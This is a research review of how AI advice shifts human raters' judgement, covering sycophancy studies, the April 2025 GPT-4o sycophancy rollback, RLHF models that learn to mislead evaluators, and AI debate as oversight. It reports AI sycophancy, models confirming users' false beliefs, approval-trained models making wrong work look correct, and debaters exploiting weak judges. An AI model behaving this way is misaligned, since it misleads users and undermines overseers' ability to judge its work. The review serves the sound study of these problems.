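| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "sad" answers over baseline, in percentage points | Own answer changed after a disagreement |
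|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11.3% |

Both the network's answers and the label contributed to the drift. The answers leaned further towards "sad" than people's did, and Glickman and Sharot suggest the network's were also more consistent, which would make the pattern easier to learn. They think the label mattered because participants expected an AI to be better at the task.

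The last two columns show that people who believed they had an AI partner gave way in about a third of disagreements, whether the answers came from an AI or from people. But their own judgement drifted less than half as far when the answers came from people. A rater who estimated a model's influence from how often they remembered deferring to it could therefore be badly wrong about how far their independent judgement had moved.

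### Three algorithms and a cloud of dots

In the next experiment, 120 people watched 100 dots move across a screen for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they did 30 with each of three algorithms, labelled A, B and C. One algorithm always gave the correct percentage. A biased one overestimated it by 25 points on average. A noisy one was also off by about 25 points, but it was too low as often as it was too high.

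Participants first gave their own estimate, then decided how much weight it and the algorithm's answer should each get in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's answer only after that, so, as with the faces, any change in their estimates had to come from what they had learned on earlier trials.

Participants overestimated by an average of 0.6 points when working alone and 2.7 points when working beside the biased algorithm. The accurate algorithm reduced the average size of their errors from 15.0 points to 13.5. The noisy one had no detectable effect on either measure. When 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, they overestimated by 5.0 points on average, and their bias grew by about a point per block. That average was only a fifth of the algorithm's bias, but the sessions were short.

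The biased algorithm pushed people's estimates upwards but did not measurably increase the average size of their errors, so monitoring only their accuracy would not have revealed the bias. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 290 people. AI recommendations led participants to require less evidence before deciding and to make different errors, but their overall performance stayed the same. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A developer who tests raters on questions with known answers should therefore check which way they err as well as how often.

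### Which algorithm people held responsible

At the end, Glickman and Sharot asked participants how far each algorithm had influenced their responses, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Participants rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased one, by 0.8 to 1.4 points (95% confidence interval). They gave the biased and noisy algorithms similar ratings, although only the biased one had skewed their estimates.

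Measured influence didn't follow this order. Glickman and Sharot report that the biased algorithm made people more biased by as much as the accurate one made them more accurate. A rise in bias and a fall in error are different quantities, so the researchers compared them by standardising each person's results across the three algorithms. This method captures how clearly one algorithm stood out from the others but ignores the size of the effect. Someone who moved by 1 point beside one algorithm and 0 beside the other two gets the same score as someone who moved by 10, 0 and 0. A second method, which divided each change by the person's baseline, gave a very imprecise result. Neither method found a significant difference, and the raw changes of 2.0 and 1.5 points were similar, but the experiment doesn't establish that the two influences were exactly equal.

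Participants sensed that algorithms had influenced them but were wrong about which ones, so they lacked source awareness. We don't know whether they had change awareness, because nobody asked them if their estimates had moved up or down.

The ratings fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory well. An accurate adviser is a plausible influence, and the other two algorithms were equally far from the truth, so an outsider who knew only their accuracy would probably have ranked the algorithms' influence the same way. Another possibility is that participants, who had been deciding how much weight to give each algorithm in the joint answer, thought the question was about that weight. If they gave the accurate algorithm the most weight, they were right that it influenced the joint answers most. It would have been clearer to ask about the estimates they made before seeing any advice. The risk for a developer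 is that raters who are asked which model influenced them most will name the one they trusted most.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) offers some evidence that self-reports are more informative than this. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples as healthy or diseased, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave recommendations on 60 samples and was wrong about only one kind, such as those with 60% dark cells. The participants then classified 25 samples without it.

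In the last phase of the third experiment, which had 243 participants, the AI was off and the task was easy. People who had worked with the AI still misclassified 24% of the critical samples, compared with 6% for those who had never had it. They were also more likely than the unassisted group to classify evenly mixed samples, which the AI had never labelled, in the direction of its error. The AI's influence therefore continued after its advice stopped and extended to new cases, at least for the few minutes the experiment lasted. A third group, who had read a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. In the second experiment, with 198 people, the same warning had roughly halved the errors.

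Across the three experiments, people who repeated more of the AI's errors while it was advising them also said they had followed its advice more (correlations of 0.49 to 0.58), so their reports helped show who had been influenced. But they were reporting on advice they had seen and accepted, which is much easier to remember than a gradual change in one's own judgment. In the third experiment, more than four in five of the people with AI advice said they had noticed errors, and their average estimates of the error rate were 19% and 20%, close to the true 17%, but they still followed the wrong advice on about a third of the critical samples.

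### From dots to social judgements and text

Glickman and Sharot's last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Fifty participants first looked at six faces of different races and genders and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times and chose the white man 32% of the time. They then viewed sets of three generated images, for 1.5 seconds each, and repeated the task, choosing the white man 38% of the time. In a control group of 50 who viewed abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The images contained no argument or advice, which makes the result relevant to raters who only read a model's output. But participants knew the images were meant to show financial managers, so some may have treated them as information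 about the profession.

Most of the other studies used perceptual tasks that had a correct answer, and their algorithms gave verdicts without explanation. A few studies have since used language models instead. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. In two of the four experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions of the strangers based on traits the researchers had selected. Advice that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their original bias. But the advice stayed on the screen while people chose, and they never judged alone again afterwards, so they may have followed it without changing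 how they judged.

A language model can also bias people through the evidence it selects. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Random examples of the true rule could contradict a wrong guess, but a default GPT model behaved much like one told to offer examples that confirmed the user's guess. Examples that were all correct could still leave a person more convinced of a wrong guess, which would make this influence harder to spot than repeated wrong judgments.

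Drift is also harder to detect in judgements of quality than in judgements of dots. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among ideas generated by AI. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings were so unstable that only a change of more than 4.4 points could be counted with confidence as a real change of mind. A shift of a point or two in one rater's standards could not be distinguished from that variation.

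Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and had it pick the ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. Because every participant read AI-generated ideas, the study can't show whether reading them caused any of the change.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) provides the main evidence against a large effect outside the laboratory. Spiro looked for language models' biases in the forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, forecasts moved towards language models' predictions. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for this, the models had no detectable influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.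 It also used later models, such as GPT-4o, to stand in for the models forecasters could have consulted in early 2023. And Metaculus forecasters were considerably more accurate than any of these models, so they had less reason to defer to a model than a rater does when judging work beyond their own expertise.

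## Users who approved of conversations that misled them

In daily life, chatbot users rarely fill in questionnaires about how the chatbot influenced them, but some click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A user who notices that a conversation has misled them will presumably click thumbs-down, so these ratings are indirect evidence of what people notice outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared users' ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, against signs that those conversations had misled them.

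### False beliefs, borrowed values and scripted actions

Sharma and colleagues describe three ways a conversation can go wrong, using the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, the person might come to believe, wrongly, that the site is degraded scrubland. In value judgement distortion, they might know the facts but feel pressed to put economic needs first when they care more about the forest. In action distortion, their facts and values might be intact, but they submit an AI-written public comment that doesn't express their position.

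The researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or what they did after the conversation. For example, if a user asks what to text a partner, sends the suggested words unchanged and returns for the next message, they have handed over a personal decision, which creates potential for action distortion. But the words may have been exactly what the user wanted to say. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only if the transcript contained signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

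They applied this scheme to 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each distortion. On a test set, over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations (roughly 1,100), and severe potential for value judgement distortion or action distortion was rarer. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% (about 720) and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers found no actual value judgement distortion in this sample. They think the true rates are higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.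 About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Claude most often created a risk of false belief by sycophantically agreeing with something the user already suspected. It seldom had to invent anything. In one group of conversations, users described being watched or stalked, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users took this as proof and added new suspects. Because these users were already suspicious, a transcript can't show how much of their final conviction came from Claude.

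### Which conversations users liked

Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a different dataset of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up among conversations with each kind of distortion with the share among all rated conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs of actual distortion |
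|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Far below average |
| Action | Above average | Far below average |

Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief were thus more satisfied than the average user, and Sharma and colleagues infer that reality distortion can happen without the user's awareness. The larger December sample offers some support for this. In one group of about 50 cases, users said things like "you've opened my eyes" and then acted on their new beliefs, for example by sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most users in the group still expressed the belief rather than regret. Bad consequences may not correct a false belief, because someone who thinks their colleagues are conspiring can read a colleague's anger as more evidence of the conspiracy.

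A similar group of about 50 users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many quickly recognised Claude's influence. They wrote "I regretted it instantly", "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", often after the recipient had rejected or blocked them.

Approval differs between false beliefs and distorted values or actions partly because of how the researchers identified each kind of distortion. They identified an adopted false belief when a user endorsed it or acted on it in the transcript, and people who endorse what a chatbot told them tend to be pleased with it. Signs of distorted values and actions often include regret, as Sharma and colleagues point out, and people who express regret tend to be displeased. A user who sent a message that wasn't really theirs and never minded would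 appear only in the middle column of the table. So the low approval in the last column doesn't show that most people with distorted actions or values notice the distortion.

Comparing the two columns for actions is more informative. Users who let Claude make personal decisions for them gave above-average ratings overall, while those whose conversations also contained signs that this had gone wrong gave ratings far below average. Evidently, most people didn't mind handing over the decision, but were dissatisfied when it turned out badly. These were different users, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

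Sharma and colleagues list further reasons for caution. They treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, so a user may have clicked thumbs-up for a helpful passage unrelated to the distortion. The raters chose to give feedback, and they may differ from other users. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. High approval might also reflect what the researchers call a robust human desire to defer, since people who ask for a script usually like getting one. The researchers could largely rule out the explanation that users rate personal advice more kindly than computer code, because the pattern was consistent across subjects.

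### Regret as a late and partial signal

Users' statements of regret contain information that the other self-reports in these studies often lack. Someone who writes "it wasn't me" about a message the chatbot drafted shows both change awareness and source awareness without being asked about either.

But users can come to regret a message after they have rated it. For example, a user might ask for a break-up message on Monday, click thumbs-up and send it, then wish by Wednesday that they had written something kinder. A developer who trains on Monday's rating would treat the message as good, even though the user would have given it a thumbs-down on Wednesday.

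Regret can also be mistaken. A partner may have been about to leave anyway, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" may be blaming the chatbot for a decision they had already made. Failing to notice the chatbot's influence is probably common too, because someone whose message gets a warm reply has little reason to ask whether the words were their own. Regret therefore depends on how things turned out as well as on whether the chatbot influenced the decision.

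Some Claude users reconsidered after someone blocked them or sent them an angry reply. Paid raters would rarely have that experience, because they choose between two answers and move on to the next pair. A rater whose standards have shifted would be more like the users who adopted a false belief and stayed satisfied.

### A reward model on the same kinds of request

User ratings are only one source of training data. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers might correct for users' tastes. Sharma and colleagues tested one about the same size as Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which a user sought validation or asked what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to elicit a harmful kind of support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. Opus classified every answer by whether it encouraged the user to give up their own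 judgement, for instance by delivering a moral verdict instead of asking what mattered to them.

The researchers then selected the answer that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger samples of the 32. If the reward model gave lower scores to answers that took over the user's judgement, their share of the selected answers should have fallen as the samples grew, and if it gave them higher scores, their share should have risen. Their share barely changed, so the reward model behaved much more like one that ignored this trait than one that strongly penalised it. For example, if 12 of the 32 answers to a prompt take over the user's judgement, a reward model that ignored the trait would pick one of those 12 about three times in eight, while one that strongly penalised it would almost always pick from the other 20.

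The reward model showed no strong preference for such answers, a milder result than the user ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably protect against them either. The researchers warn that Opus sometimes classified answers differently when there was no apparent difference between them, which could hide a real preference in either direction. The prompts were also artificial and extreme. Sonnet 4.5 had already gone through training before it wrote the answers, so the worst ones may have been missing from the samples.

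### Why a flattering model can seem fair

Experiments can supply the comparison that the Claude ratings lack. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,405 Americans to an adviser that either took their side in a personal conflict or told them they were wrong. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns.

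The table gives the estimated difference that the flattering adviser made compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the advice | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varied label | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
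| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the flattering adviser, which left them surer of themselves, higher than the critical one. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with the critical adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one.

The figures don't show how much flattery alone affected people. In the live conversations, the critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference comes from criticism lowering people's confidence. The researchers had no neutral adviser for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Still, the flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did on the same conversations.

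The middle experiment also varied whether participants thought an AI or a person had written the advice, though an AI wrote all of it. Those who thought a person had written it trusted it more and rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but the flattery influenced both groups to a similar degree. So when someone says they have little trust in a model, a developer can't take that as evidence that the model hasn't influenced them.

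In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues counted how often participants called the adviser objective, neutral or unbiased when they wrote about their impressions. Participants did so in 7% of reflections on the flattering model and 8% of reflections on the critical one, a difference that could easily be chance. That similarity is more telling than how often the remarks occurred. One participant praised "helpful guidance free from bias". The later article describes such remarks about flattering models as frequent, which 7% hardly supports, but nobody had asked participants about objectivity, so more of them may have thought it without writing it.

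When Cheng and colleagues did ask about objectivity directly, in the experiment with labels, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. They think perceived objectivity makes flattery more effective. But participants rated objectivity after reading the advice, so those who found it convincing may have called it objective for that reason.

A flattering reply can seem balanced because its main fault is an omission. The flattering model suggested considering how the other person saw the conflict in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the critical model did so much more often. A user could check every sentence, find nothing false and still not consider the other person's view.

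Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar blind spot in politics. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed one of four political topics with chatbots based on four language models. Some chatbots validated participants' opinions and others challenged them. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose them when they could. Talking with an agreeable chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Yet people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This extends a pattern from the autocomplete experiment on social media, in which writers who shared the assistant's view were a third as likely as others to disagree that its suggestions were balanced.

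Rathje and colleagues also found that validation explained why people liked the agreeable chatbots, while a one-sided choice of facts explained why their opinions hardened. Removing the compliments might therefore make a model less enjoyable without making it much less influential. Users who watch out for flattery could likewise miss the one-sided facts that harden their opinions.

The number-rule task in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* has a correct answer, unlike personal conflicts and politics, where one could argue that the agreeable chatbots were right to support people. Among 105 people who worked with an unmodified GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, though individual changes varied widely. Very few of them discovered the rule. Among people who saw random examples of the rule instead, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times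 the share in the GPT group.

The newest experiment complicates the earlier findings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. In separate tests where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

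Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they changed their opinions at about the same rate whichever version they talked to. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were also more likely to become less confident than those who talked to the unmodified one. Still, the result is a reason not to treat high approval as proof of influence, since people may enjoy agreement without being changed by it.

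Users also rated the strongly sycophantic version no higher than the unmodified one. That may be because the unmodified model was already agreeable, siding with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one test. If so, making a model franker would lower its ratings, but making it more flattering wouldn't raise them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that gave too much weight to ratings of this kind. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

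OpenAI first explained the problem on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blaming too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report how much of the problem came from the clicks.

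Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Expert testers spent time talking with the model too. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these vague misgivings and the favourable user data, and it released the model.

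The testers were judging the model's behaviour, and neither account describes any attempt to check whether the model had changed anyone's opinions. So the episode isn't direct evidence about whether people notice changes in their own views. It does suggest that people can sense a change in a model before they can name it. A questionnaire that asked only whether the model was sycophantic might have missed what the testers had noticed. They also knew earlier versions well and were looking for differences, which gave them an advantage over most users.

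In the second account, OpenAI said the release was the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy to its release checks and invite some users to try models early. It still described thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and said it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

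In its first account, OpenAI had already said it would change how it collected and used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Measuring satisfaction later could capture some of the regret that an immediate click misses. It would help less with people like the Claude users who had acted on a false belief and still held it, because they could stay satisfied for as long as they believed it.

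## Evaluators persuaded on questions with known answers

A user can stay satisfied with a chatbot whether it taught them something true or something false. Opinion scales don't separate these cases either, because the user's views move in both. Researchers can tell them apart when the question has a known answer. They record a person's answer before and after the person reads a model's argument, then compare both answers with the truth. Someone who goes from wrong to right is better informed, and someone who goes from right to wrong has been misled.

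### When a changed rater is a better one

A developer who treats every change the model causes in a rater's views as contamination could discard good labels. Suppose a rater believes that antibiotics cure colds and prefers answers that recommend them. After a week of reading accurate answers, the rater knows that colds are viral and prefers answers that advise rest. The rater's views have changed a lot, and the later labels are better. The accurate algorithm in the moving-dots experiment had a similar effect on a small scale, as people who worked with it made smaller errors.

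This argument holds when the rater's changes of mind lead towards the truth more often than away from it. For questions with two possible answers, a simple formula shows when that happens:

change in accuracy = d × (q − p)

Here p is the share of questions the rater gets right alone, q is the share the model gets right, and d is the share of disagreements in which the rater gives way. The model is right and the rater wrong on q × (1 − p) of the questions, and the reverse is true on p × (1 − q). The difference is q − p, so the rater's accuracy changes by d × (q − p). If the rater is right 60% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and the rater gives way in half of their disagreements, the rater's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. If the model is right only half the time, the rater's accuracy falls by 5 points.

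The formula assumes that the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and that the rater is persuaded by wrong answers as readily as by right ones. A rater who can tell good arguments from bad will do better than the formula predicts. But a rater will do worse if the model argues more convincingly when it is wrong, and training on human approval could teach a model to do that.

### Approval without correctness

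*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of this kind of reading had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program to test it.

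The researchers compared evaluations of each model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they based the reward on an automatic check that imitated how evaluators tested code. Evaluators didn't know which version they were judging.

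After training, evaluators approved of the models' work more often, but the models were hardly more correct.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
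| Programming, imitation of human testing | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become careless. On the reading task they used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correct answers instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often than the models trained on approval. The flaw was therefore in the approval signal, not in reinforcement learning itself.

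The time limit probably made the reading task much harder. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, and a typical reader would read perhaps a fifth of that in three minutes. Ordinary rating can be just as hurried, but the error rates don't apply to raters with time to check. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and dated from 2023.

The evaluators didn't give their own answers before seeing the model's, so the experiment can't show how many had a correct view and lost it. It does show that training a model on human approval can make people worse at judging it, and Wen and colleagues point out that those people include the model's developers. A developer who spot-checks a few answers may find them as convincing as the raters did.

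*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF raised ratings while making misleading language more common. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

### Two advisers instead of one

Debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge, is meant to protect people from a persuasive model. Its proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

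*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an influential early test, gave debaters a text that the judges couldn't see. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help, according to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). With AI judges, accuracy rose as the two debaters became more persuasive but fell as a single adviser became more persuasive.

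Those judges had little reason to hold a view about the text beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people did have views, COVID-19. From 650 candidates they selected 68 Americans, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

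For each claim, a judge first answered true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then had three rounds of discussion, either with two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or with a single copy arguing for one side, which was wrong about half the time. Judges could ask questions, and at the end they gave a new answer and confidence, with a written justification. The study has 448 sessions of each kind.

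Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single adviser. With the single adviser, accuracy fell most among judges with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to about 56%. Sceptical judges improved with both formats, and the difference between the formats was too small for them to rule out chance.

In sessions with a single adviser, judges gave way 75% of the time when the adviser correctly disagreed with them, and 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong and they had been right. This suggests they had some ability to recognise a bad argument. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, yet judges ended up on the adviser's side in 60% of all disagreements.

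The single adviser did badly partly because the researchers made it argue for the wrong side so often. Judges gave the right final answer in 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and in 37% where it was wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 80% of the time, about 75% of their final answers would be right, which is better than after debate. This is the strongest evidence here that being persuaded can make someone a better rater. It is less reassuring about training, because judges still sided with the adviser in 63% of the sessions where it was wrong, so a model trained on those verdicts would be rewarded for most of its wrong arguments.

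### Judges who began with the wrong idea

The COVID-19 judges had probably read about the subject for years. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with newer models and less familiar topics. The 507 participants, recruited through Prolific, first chose between two general statements about a technology, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers used these answers to balance each condition between people whose first choice was right and people whose first choice was wrong.

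Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. After three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose again and rated their confidence again. Each person judged only one debate or heard only one adviser, so earlier sessions couldn't affect the result.

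Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 judges. A single adviser, again right about half the time, left accuracy almost unchanged among 80 judges (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The difference between the final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could be due to chance.

The changes of mind are more informative than the totals. For both studies, the table shows the share of judges who switched answers, split by whether their first answer was right.

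| Study and format | Judgements | Wrong first answers that judges corrected | Right first answers that judges abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 448 | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 80 | 41% | 44% |

Judges corrected about as many mistakes with one adviser as with two. The main effect of debate was to stop them from giving up right answers. In the newer study, people who heard a single adviser were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so it was impossible to tell from a change of mind alone whether they had improved.

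In the newer study, judges in the debate condition overturned wrong answers about three times as often as right ones, so guessing again does not by itself explain their gain in accuracy. Because they started below 50%, fresh guesses would also have moved their accuracy up towards 50%, but would have overturned right and wrong answers equally often.

Judges' earlier beliefs still influenced their answers after the debate. Those who began with the wrong general idea improved from 20.0% to 44.4% on the specific question, which is still worse than guessing. It is also unclear how much judges learned about the topic. Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people about a related point that the debate hadn't covered, and 58.4% answered correctly, compared with 50.6% on the question before the debate. Chance could explain this difference, though the researchers treat it as a sign that the benefit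 carries over. The researchers wrote the statements, and no outside expert checked them.

Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own AI judges improved much less consistently than people did, and some became less accurate.

Debate has also been tested as a training method, though the evidence is early. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training made models less likely to raise their score without doing the task properly when AI judges provided the feedback. Carro and colleagues also describe an experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its mistakes, even as accuracy rose.

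### Confidence as a warning sign

Developers could discard labels that raters gave with low confidence, or give them less weight. This would protect against misled raters only if those who had changed their minds for the worse felt less confident than those who had changed them for the better.

In Wen and colleagues' study, more of the evaluators on the reading task accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF, so their confidence gave no sign that they were mistaken. On the programming task, most of the increase in accepted wrong answers was at 75% confidence, possibly because the evaluators knew how easy it is to miss a bug. The researchers advise caution about these confidence ratings because the pay scheme discouraged people from choosing the middle of the scale.

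Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if right (0.1²) and 0.81 if wrong (0.9²), and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after hearing one side from a single adviser, which is worse than if they had always answered 50%, and 0.231 after a debate, which is only slightly better than 0.25. They were overconfident in both formats.

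In the newer study, confidence rose most with a single adviser, from 57.4 to 73.4, even though accuracy did not improve. With a debate, confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9. Some judges then discussed the debate with one another, which raised their average confidence from 65.8 to 71.1 while their accuracy stayed at about 62% or 63%. Reading a model's argument may therefore make raters surer without making them more accurate.

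High confidence after a debate was a better sign of a correct answer than a rise in confidence. Of all the judges who had seen a debate on their question, 61.3% were right. Accuracy was 74.0% among those with a confidence of at least 75. It was 75.0% among those at 85 or above, but a developer who kept only their labels would have just 27.6% of the data left. Weighting votes by confidence made little difference. When Carro and colleagues sorted judges into 72 groups of three, weighted votes gave the right answer in 47 groups and simple majority votes in 45.

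In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether they had noticed something wrong with an argument. The 369 judges read debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, without changing the facts of the story. They rewrote the correct side's speeches as often as the incorrect side's.

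The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points. That is probably more than a typical slanted argument would achieve, because the researchers kept only debates in which the change had swayed at least one AI judge. Asked afterwards, 55% of the people who had read an altered debate said they had noticed biased argument, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one, so a yes was almost no evidence that a debate had been altered. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate correctly named the altered side.

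Judges who identified the slant sided with it less often than the others (48% against 63%). Noticing the slant may have helped them resist it. But they answered the question about slant after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased.

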